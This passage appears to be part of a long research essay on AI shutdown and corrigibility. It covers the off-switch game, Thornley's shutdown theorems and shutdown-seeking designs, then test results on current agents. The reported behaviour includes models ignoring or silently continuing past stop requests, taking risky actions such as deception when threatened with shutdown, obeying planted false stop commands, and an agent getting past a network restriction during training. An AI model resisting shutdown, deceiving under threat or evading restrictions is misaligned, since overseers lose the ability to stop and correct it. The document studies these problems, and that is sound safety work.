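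The experiment also differs from Orseau and Armstrong's setting, in which the agent has no choice because an interruption overrides its action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends such mechanisms, which work outside the agent's reasoning. These mechanisms would stop a model from declining a request, but not from learning to prefer work that people rarely interrupt.

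*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaire tests by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This is a reason to suspect reward-based training, but the tests recorded answers rather than actions, and they do not show that interruptions during training caused the stronger preference.

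Researchers could directly test whether agents learn to avoid interruption by training three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first copy would never be interrupted, the second would have its interrupted runs counted as failures, and the third would have its interrupted runs discarded from training. Researchers could then compare how the copies respond to stop requests and whether they choose tasks or partners that people interrupt less. No published experiment on language-model agents seems to have done this.

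Other recent work uses "interruptible" to mean that an agent copes well with a change of plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models and found that they often kept relying on outdated assumptions after a user revised or withdrew a request. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models could behave unpredictably when interrupted, and suggested training them to handle interruptions.

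That kind of training conflicts with safe interruptibility, under which an agent learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a robot that its owners stop at two o'clock every morning. The owners would want it to prepare for the stop without resisting it, which Orseau and Armstrong thought might need a completely different solution. The office has the same problem with its code runner, which should finish or reverse an entry in the accounts before a planned pause. To learn that, it has to anticipate pauses, and the proofs for Q-learning then no longer guarantee that it won't also learn to avoid them.

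## Agents that have no reason to resist shutdown

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. An agent that plans may see a reason to resist shutdown without ever having been stopped. If it knows that the staff can switch it off, it can work out, like Omohundro's chess robot, that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which an agent does its work well but gains nothing by staying on.

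### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the wider aim, corrigibility, in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
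4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as the system evolves.

Suppose the office's orchestrator creates a subagent to watch a supplier's share price overnight. When the staff tell the orchestrator to stop, it does, but the subagent keeps running because nobody gave it a way to receive the command. The orchestrator accepted its own shutdown but did not preserve the staff's ability to shut down the whole system. An agent that creates subsystems has to make sure that they, and anything they create, accept shutdown too. This can fail even when no agent resists shutdown, because an orchestrator may give a subagent its task without including instructions for stopping.

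The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower definition, under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes this difficult, since a program that did nothing would meet the others. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent not try to cause a shutdown, because encouraging one may be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe.

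Accepting shutdown does not make an agent beneficial. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. For example, an agent that obeys every stop command can still do harm before anyone issues one.

### The off-switch game

An agent might accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can do nothing, act immediately (which includes disabling its off switch), or defer to the person. If it defers, it proposes the action and leaves the switch working, and the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

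Suppose the orchestrator is deciding whether to cancel an order. It estimates that cancelling is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while doing nothing is worth 0.

- If it acts, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it defers to someone who never makes a mistake, that person blocks the harmful cancellations, and it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- If it defers to someone who decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, that person allows 60 per cent of the good cancellations and 40 per cent of the harmful ones. It expects 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2.

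The agent defers to the person who makes no mistakes because that person knows something it doesn't. It stops deferring to the fallible one because acting on its own estimate is worth more. With these numbers, it defers only if the person's error rate is below one third.

That limit falls as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
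|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that learns people's preferences by watching them will usually grow more confident, so it may have less reason to defer as it improves. Its confidence may also be misplaced. The agent people most need to stop is one that is 99 per cent sure but wrong, and it has as little reason to defer as one that is equally sure and right.

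Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns a person's goals from what the person does. Carey points out that a shutdown button is a last resort for when the agent has already refused a suggestion and its programmers think it is malfunctioning, and that the button should still work if they made large mistakes elsewhere in the design. He recommends a small module that can override the agent's actions and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system could probably fit within the CIRL approach, but left it as a goal for further work.

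Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, modify the game so that the person reasons well but within limits. They prove that an agent will stay under such a person's supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. Representing this uncertainty does not guarantee that the agent will defer.

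They also find that the common training practice of asking people which of two answers is better can make those people look less reliable than they are. Suppose an employee compares a thorough supplier report with a more readable one and can't say that either is better overall. Forced to choose, she picks the thorough one on Monday and the readable one on Thursday. A model trained on her answers would treat the reversal as an error, which gives an agent less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues would let people leave such pairs unranked.

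### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley's theorems, published in 2024, start from an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Running on is worth 10 to the agent. The table gives the expected value of each choice for three different values of being off:

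| Value of being off | Prevent a press | Leave the button alone | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |

Leaving the button alone is the best choice in this table only if the two outcomes are exactly equal. Thornley's first theorem shows more generally that an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably choose to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably choose to cause one.

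His second result, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either to keep running or to stop. An assistant that can tell a good supplier report from a slightly better one will rarely be exactly indifferent between the two.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) adds that Thornley's agents will often manipulate the button even when they have to give something up to do so, and that patience can strengthen the incentive. Suppose an agent could finish 100 more reports, each worth 1. If it values each report at half the one before, the series is worth about 2. If it values each at only 1 per cent less than the one before, the series is worth about 63, so it would give up far more to keep running. This is an awkward trade-off because long projects need patient agents.

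The first theorem depends on six assumptions. Five describe the agent's preferences and planning. Its preferences don't depend on which other options are available, they never form a cycle, and it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also doesn't mind which of two equally good outcomes it gets, and it plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, only what happens as a result.

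Thorstad argues that the sixth assumption leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant from the pavement than not eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has objected. Similarly, an agent might treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful, or it might value compliance for its own sake. Either way, its preference to keep running could disappear once someone asked it to stop.

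This reply works best for the cases that interest Thorstad, in which people urgently warn an agent that it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. If staff stop a routine supplier report to save money, their request is weak evidence of danger, and the agent may have to care about obedience for its own sake. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an agent to dislike manipulating its button. The theorem therefore leaves open a practical question about training, which Thorstad thinks people have answered too pessimistically.

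Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations if it has many ways to stay on. Their model assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In situations that training never covered, swapping two values in a set of rewards that favours shutdown can produce one that favours staying on. When there are many ways to stay on, most of the sets the agent might learn favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely, because current models carry lessons over to new situations. A model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either, but lessons would have to carry over just as well to stop requests for this objection to apply to shutdown.

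### Having no preference about when to stop

An agent that was exactly indifferent between stopping early and stopping late would not solve Thornley's problem. Suppose it is indifferent between stopping at noon with two reports finished and stopping at six with five finished. If the staff then supply slightly better data for the afternoon, the agent will slightly prefer the later stop and have a reason to prevent a shutdown at noon.

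Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between stopping earlier and stopping later, even if one option is made slightly better. Similarly, a person who can't decide between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided after the law firm adds £100 to the salary. Thornley's rule is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent stops. A POST agent prefers writing three good reports to two if both trajectories end at noon, and six to five if both end in the evening. It has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to change when it stops.

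Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to follow this rule in 2026. In their grid worlds, which Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins during a limited number of steps, and moving onto a button gives it more steps. Their reward method, DReST, discounts the reward for repeating trajectories of the same length, which encourages the agent to vary how long it runs. They scored the trained agents on two measures:

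- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), where Pr(*l*) is the probability of a run of length *l*. It is highest when every available length is equally likely.
- Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have expected to collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

A made-up grid shows how the measures work. An agent can collect at most one coin in a short run and four in a long run, and every agent collects as many as it can in the time it has.

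| Chance of choosing the long run | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. They had learned to work well within each run length and showed almost no tendency towards longer runs.

Thorstad's main objection rests on the last column of the table. If the long run offered 100 coins, an ordinary agent would collect 100 and a perfectly neutral one would average 50.5. The gap can grow without limit while the neutral agent still scores perfectly on both neutrality and usefulness. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday idea. The office could avoid much of the loss by setting the agent's working hours itself, because a neutral agent gives up coins only when it controls how long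 it runs. This would be harder for a project whose length nobody can predict.

The agent delays its own shutdown in half its runs, and this random choice is meant as evidence that it has no preference about how long it runs. It can still be called safe because, in theory, an agent without that preference would not give anything up to interfere with a real shutdown switch. Cullen and colleagues also worked with language models, but the grid results are weak evidence about those, because a language model's training may give it other reasons to finish what it has started.

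### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A simpler idea is to penalise disobedience. If an agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command and gains 10 for each report it finishes, it does best by stopping unless it could finish more than 100 further reports. A larger penalty raises that threshold but does not remove it.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that no finite penalty on an ordinary scale of value can make disobedience impermissible in every case. They propose ranking the stop command above every task, much as a dictionary puts "azure" before "bad" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. The agent would first check which options obey the command, then compare the quality of the work only among those. They call these preferences non-Archimedean because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

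The ranking also has to depend on what people have asked for. Staff prefer the agent off when they say "stop" and on when they say "continue". An agent that put a fixed value on being off would have a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, as in Thornley's table. Benavoli and colleagues warn that this dependence is simple to describe but hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

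Perez points out that the proposal depends on the systems around the agent being able to reach a safe condition after a sudden stop, and this assumption is weak. An absolute rule would give the office's code runner no time to reverse a half-finished accounting entry, so something else would have to reverse it. The staff could define "stop" to include a short clean-up, but then the agent would have to judge when the clean-up is finished.

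Absolute priority is also hard to combine with uncertainty. If the agent ranked its *chance* of obeying above all its work, it could spend the whole day checking for missed commands, since even a tiny improvement in that chance would outrank any amount of work. A designer could apply the rule only to commands that have arrived, but then the agent would be free to avoid receiving them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* addresses part of this problem with a ranking that includes preserving people's access to the switch as well as obedience.

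### Agents whose main goal is shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the opposite approach, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also discussed. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work if it can't achieve that. An AI too weak to reach the off switch does the work, while one capable enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off.

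The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the developers is also enough to escape it. The outer one is as strong as they can make it. A simple, fast off switch sits between the two. For example, if the developers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page and tell the AI that a single visit will shut it down. Conitzer compares the design to a pressure valve and describes it as a tripwire that the AI wants to trigger.

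He shows that the plan would prevent developers from ever creating a dangerous AI if four things were true for every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop creating stronger AI.

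The argument is that before a dangerous AI could exist, developers would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. Conitzer calls the assumptions behind this strong and lists them to show how much could go wrong. Developers may fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, or jump too far from one model to the next. An AI whose training taught it to complete every objective might finish its other work before shutting itself down.

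Perez singles out the assumption about developers, which no engineer can guarantee. A company could not sell a new model that kept switching itself off, but it could fix that by strengthening the inner sandbox. Conitzer expects companies to be tempted to do this, and fears a race in which they make the switch harder and harder to reach.

Such an agent isn't fully interruptible, because it seeks shutdown. If it couldn't reach the switch, it might still gather power to do so. People might also come to depend on it, and then lose it when it solved the puzzle. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve. He offers the method as an addition to other safety measures, which could make the useful work itself less dangerous.

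### How current models respond

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests designed to provoke it. Thorstad reports that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models that Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined, so part of it may have come from confusion about what the operators wanted. Perez notes that the scenarios are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

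In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 21 models in less extreme situations, using generated workplace scenarios that contained no harmful requests. Each scenario included a pressure that might tempt the agent to take a particular risky action, and a harmless alternative. Another model, GPT-4o, judged what the agent did. When the pressure was a threatened shutdown or restriction, the agents took the risky action in 15.8 per cent of cases. The average over all five kinds of pressure was 20.9 per cent, and the temptation to save effort produced the highest rate, 26.0 per cent.

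The 15.8 per cent covers risky actions such as deception and the release of private data, so it does not measure how often agents refuse to stop. An agent that lied under threat of shutdown would count even if it would have obeyed a stop command a minute later. The figure suggests that current agents are less tempted by self-preservation than by a convenient shortcut. But the agents considered the risky action in only 17.3 per cent of the shutdown cases, so they usually took it when they considered it. A general instruction to avoid unethical behaviour reduced GPT-4.1's overall rate only from 20 to 17 per cent.

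Biyani and colleagues measured the response to stop requests directly, and found low rates of non-compliance when models could check an operator's signature. They also ran the tests without that check, and then hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. On the command-line tasks, four of the seven models gave these results:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a planted false request |
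|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

When the models could not check who was asking, those that obeyed real requests most readily also tended to obey false ones. Perez describes a deployed agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner. Giving the stop command absolute priority would make such impersonation more damaging unless the agent could verify the command.

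In 77 per cent of the cases of non-compliance without a signature check, the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed these cases.

The tests don't cover an agent that prevents the shutdown request from arriving, so one that persuaded its operator never to ask would score as perfectly compliant. Biyani and colleagues also point out that the models were pursuing goals given to them for the task. An agent with a harmful goal from its training might resist more.

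### Whether a group accepts shutdown

Biyani and colleagues tested one agent at a time. If each agent in a group ignores a stop request 3.6 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one keeps running is about 14 per cent for four agents and 52 per cent for twenty. Agents that share a model may ignore requests together more often. That would lower these chances but leave more agents running when a failure did occur.

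A stop request also has to reach every agent. If the office's staff tell the orchestrator to stop and it paraphrases the request to the code runner, the code runner receives an instruction from another agent without an operator's signature, which it would have good reason to doubt. The orchestrator should forward the original signed request, and the staff should be able to reach each agent without going through the orchestrator.

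Deference can weaken in a group even if no agent becomes more confident. In the off-switch game, if an action has an 80 per cent chance of being good, the agent defers as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time. A supervisor who sees only one agent's share of a joint plan may be wrong more often than that. Four agents that would each defer when working alone might then all stop deferring on a shared task.

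An AI that wants to stay off, like Conitzer's agents, might first create other AIs to guard against a restart. Several such AIs might also help one another shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, each should help because its choice is evidence of what similar AIs will do. A group of AIs that all wanted to be off could therefore become very active in the world before shutting down. Conitzer suggests giving each AI the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough to prevent this.

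Thornley's remedy can also leave one agent with a reason to prevent another's shutdown. Suppose the orchestrator will run until six whatever happens. If the code runner also runs until six, the group finishes ten reports, but if the staff stop the code runner at noon, it finishes seven. Both trajectories have the same length for the orchestrator, so POST allows it to prefer the one with ten reports. If it does, it has a reason to keep the staff from pressing the code runner's button, although it has no preference about whether they press its own. The code runner may have the same reason to protect the orchestrator's button.

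A designer could close this gap by measuring length as the time until the last agent in the group stops, and by forbidding interference with an authorised command to stop any agent in the group. The second rule is necessary because stopping the code runner at noon doesn't change when the last agent stops. Both rules need a list of which agents belong to the group. The office can write one for its four agents, but the list may not include a subagent that the orchestrator created ten minutes ago or the translation firm's agent.

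## The case that containment and shutdown cost too much

Someone can believe that separated components might reconnect and do harm, and still think the drawbacks of the precautions would outweigh the benefits. Engineers who isolate agents give up some of what the agents could do together. Shutting down a system can hurt people who rely on it, and whoever has the power to shut it down may misuse that power. If AI systems have interests, shutting them down may also wrong them.

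### Lost usefulness

Firms buy groups of agents for the work they do together. Anthropic's multi-agent research system easily beat a single agent, but cost much more to run. If the office stopped its four agents from sharing what they found, it would still pay for all four and might get little more than one agent could do alone.

Even a well-designed gated channel loses some information. Suppose a supplier's accounts show a healthy profit, and a footnote explains that the profit came from selling the supplier's only factory. A gateway that accepts only names, dates and figures would pass on the profit and drop the footnote. The user loses the explanation because a channel that could carry it could also leak a confidential contract.

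Restrictions on a single model have a similar drawback. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the classifiers a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, blocking many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A programmer with an ordinary bug may therefore get an answer from a weaker model than the one she chose. Anthropic also doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards.

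Customers may respond by choosing a less careful product. Suppose the office can buy an unchecked system for £8 a report or a checked one for £10. The unchecked system causes a £5,000 loss once in every 1,000 reports, and the checked one causes none. The office bears only a fifth of each loss, and its suppliers bear the rest.

| | Unchecked system | Checked system |
|---|---|---|
| Price per report | £8 | £10 |
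| Expected loss to the office | £1 | £0 |
| Expected loss to suppliers | £4 | £0 |
| Total cost to the office | £9 | £10 |
| Total cost to everyone | £13 | £10 |

The office saves £1 by choosing the system that costs everyone £3 more. This strengthens the objection, because a developer that adds checks may lose the sale without making anyone safer. A possible remedy is to require the office to compensate its suppliers in full, which would make the checked system cheaper for the office too.

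### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the release, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered those inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
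| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials about Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a large cloud provider, had told officials that its researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, and users lost access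 to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

#### The government's argument

Officials said they had tried persuasion first. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official describing the controls as "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Another source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and fixed the fault or paused access. The administration regarded Mythos-level models as a special case and wanted time to strengthen its own defences before the public could use one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

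Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But that order set up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government before release, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice of the launch several times and heard no objection.

#### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the fault was narrow and had led to no known harm, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

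Anthropic later tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted to it. The published evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, but the government never published its own evidence.

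#### Who bore the cost

In an open letter, 126 security specialists asked the government to lift the controls (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). They argued that defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, while attackers could still use comparable models. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) also reported a complaint that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2. If so, some users had moved to a developer over which the US government had much less influence.

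Other firms lost part of their own products. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies which had built Fable 5 into their software could face interruptions even if all their staff were American. Some might not know they depended on it, because their systems switched to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could probably fall back on a weaker one. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total loss.

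Access returned gradually. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which exempted approved organisations from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Everyone else had to wait, so for several days some organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the one with more. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, a small but permanent drawback.

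No agent had escaped or refused to stop, so the June withdrawal is little evidence of whether stopping a runaway system would be worth the disruption. It does show that a shutdown can affect many people it wasn't aimed at. The order concerned foreign nationals, but the company cut off everyone. It would not have needed to if it could have separated foreign nationals from other users in an afternoon. The order might still have been a bad one, but it would have caused much less disruption.

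### Global measures against a rogue AI

The costs are of a different order when the target is already everywhere. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, considered an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looked at three things that a government could in principle do quickly and alone:

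- explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics over a wide area;
- shut down the global internet;
- release a specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue one.

None of the three options would work reliably, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the RAND paper. All had very uncertain effects, faced severe obstacles and could cause catastrophic damage. Shutting down the internet completely would be nearly impossible because it has no central point, and the attempt would devastate the economy. The summary also warns of nuclear retaliation. The pulses could provoke it because another country might have only minutes to decide whether an explosion overhead was an attack.

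The tool AI would probably need broad access to the world's computers to do its job, although it sounds gentler. Its operators would then have a second powerful system to control, and they would have had little chance to test it against the first.

In *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer complains that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working through them. Gruetzemacher, who does plan for such emergencies, also expects terrible losses. Losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains, and a long power cut would threaten people who depend on medical equipment. He would accept catastrophic damage only to prevent an existential outcome, such as human extinction.

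This is the objectors' strongest argument. A government that knew its strongest measure might kill many people and still fail would have good reason to delay, and by the time it was certain enough to act, the measure might be even less likely to work. A plan for stopping AI that relies on such measures as a last resort may offer little protection in practice. But the same facts are a reason to spend money earlier, on keeping a dangerous system from spreading far enough to require them.

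### Power over the switch

Whoever can stop a widely used AI system has power over everyone who depends on it. One person familiar with the June directive told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer cross the White House. Whether or not such orders have a sound legal basis, this one forced Anthropic to negotiate.

According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed before the controls ended to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. These are reasonable commitments for a developer of powerful AI, but officials obtained them while controlling whether the company could sell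 its best product.

The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). That dispute doesn't prove that the June order was a reprisal, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. But an outsider can't easily distinguish a reprisal from a sincere precaution when officials keep their evidence secret.

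Companies could also exploit quick shutdowns by reporting faults in their rivals' systems. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from its own warning, but the next company to report a fault might only stand to gain. An authority that acts within a day has little time to find out whether the fault is serious.

Somebody usually has the power to shut a model down already. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from its customers before any official asked it to, and could do so for commercial reasons. Objectors sometimes conclude that nobody should have this power, but the choice is mostly about who else can use it and what they have to prove. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the repeated changes of policy. That criticism concerns how the government used its power, and would still apply if the original order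 had been justified.

### False alarms

Dangerous events are rare, so even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a firm's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags about 500 of the harmless tasks, or 0.5 per cent. Staff receive 509 alarms, of which fewer than 2 per cent are real. An employee who investigates the first twenty will probably find no real danger, and may start dismissing alarms unread.

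A more sensitive monitor would catch the tenth dangerous task but raise many more false alarms. A second check can do better if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it clears 90 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, the staff receive about 59 alarms, of which roughly one in seven is real. The second check also slightly raises the chance of missing a dangerous task.

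People also fail to use a stop when they should. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also points out that anyone can press such a button without cause, and that a sudden halt can injure riders. Escalators keep their buttons anyway because a stop delays riders by a few seconds and is usually safe. An AI system that controlled a chemical plant would need a different arrangement.

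### If AI systems have interests

Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally. If they do, shutting one down or keeping it confined might harm it. A precaution that affected thousands of copies at once could then do moral harm that nobody takes into account.

If the objection is that every ending is a serious harm, then most of the harm comes from ordinary use. The office's search agent ends when it finishes a search, and providers close enormous numbers of conversations every day. A rare emergency stop adds almost nothing to that. For emergency stops to be worse than ordinary endings, they would have to add some further harm, such as being permanent or going against the system's own objection.

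Anthropic has addressed the concern that shutdown is permanent by promising to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, November 2025). Its reasons were that models in tests had acted to avoid replacement, that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and, most speculatively, that models may have welfare.

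A mistaken shutdown is partly reversible if the weights are preserved, because they can be run again. That makes the mistake less harmful, whatever one thinks about the moral status of AI. But the weights alone don't restore a conversation or what an agent had stored in its memory, so the promise to preserve weights protects less if those are what matter. The office could keep them too by shutting its agents down without wiping the memory store, though it would first have to isolate any false instruction there.

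The same fact is a disadvantage for containment, because someone could steal a stored model or restart it without permission. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, recommends stronger protection for model weights. A company could keep retired weights offline and require two people to approve any use of them. This would cost far less than running the old models and would respect most of the possible interests that deletion would violate.

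### Cheaper stops and better preparation

Most of the measures in use are small, though objectors tend to describe the largest ones. A limit on which websites an agent can reach, a separate memory section for each agent or a spending cap takes a few hours to set up and interrupts hardly anyone. Gruetzemacher argues that organisations could introduce circuit breakers for accidental failures now, with relatively little political difficulty. Small measures do stop less than large ones, and a spending cap won't contain an agent that can do damage without spending money.

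Preparation also makes a large stop less harmful. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and hold regular exercises, and note that there are still no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher adds that governments will be more willing to shut down infrastructure in time if hospitals and food suppliers can cope without it. An ordinary firm can prepare simply by listing every program that calls a particular model and testing a substitute, and one that had done this before 12 June would have lost much less.

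The leading developers have since stopped some of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models.

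OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, so a short pause doesn't seem to have damaged the company badly. The September pause may do more damage. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests. Outsiders can't easily judge what either company lost. Both companies chose what to pause and when, and their customers kept the existing models, so these pauses were much less severe than the order in June.

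### Comparing the expected costs

A small calculation, using only assumed inputs, shows when a stop is worthwhile. A firm receives an alarm that has a 2 per cent chance of being real, as in the single-monitor example. It can ignore the alarm, pause one agent, or shut everything down.

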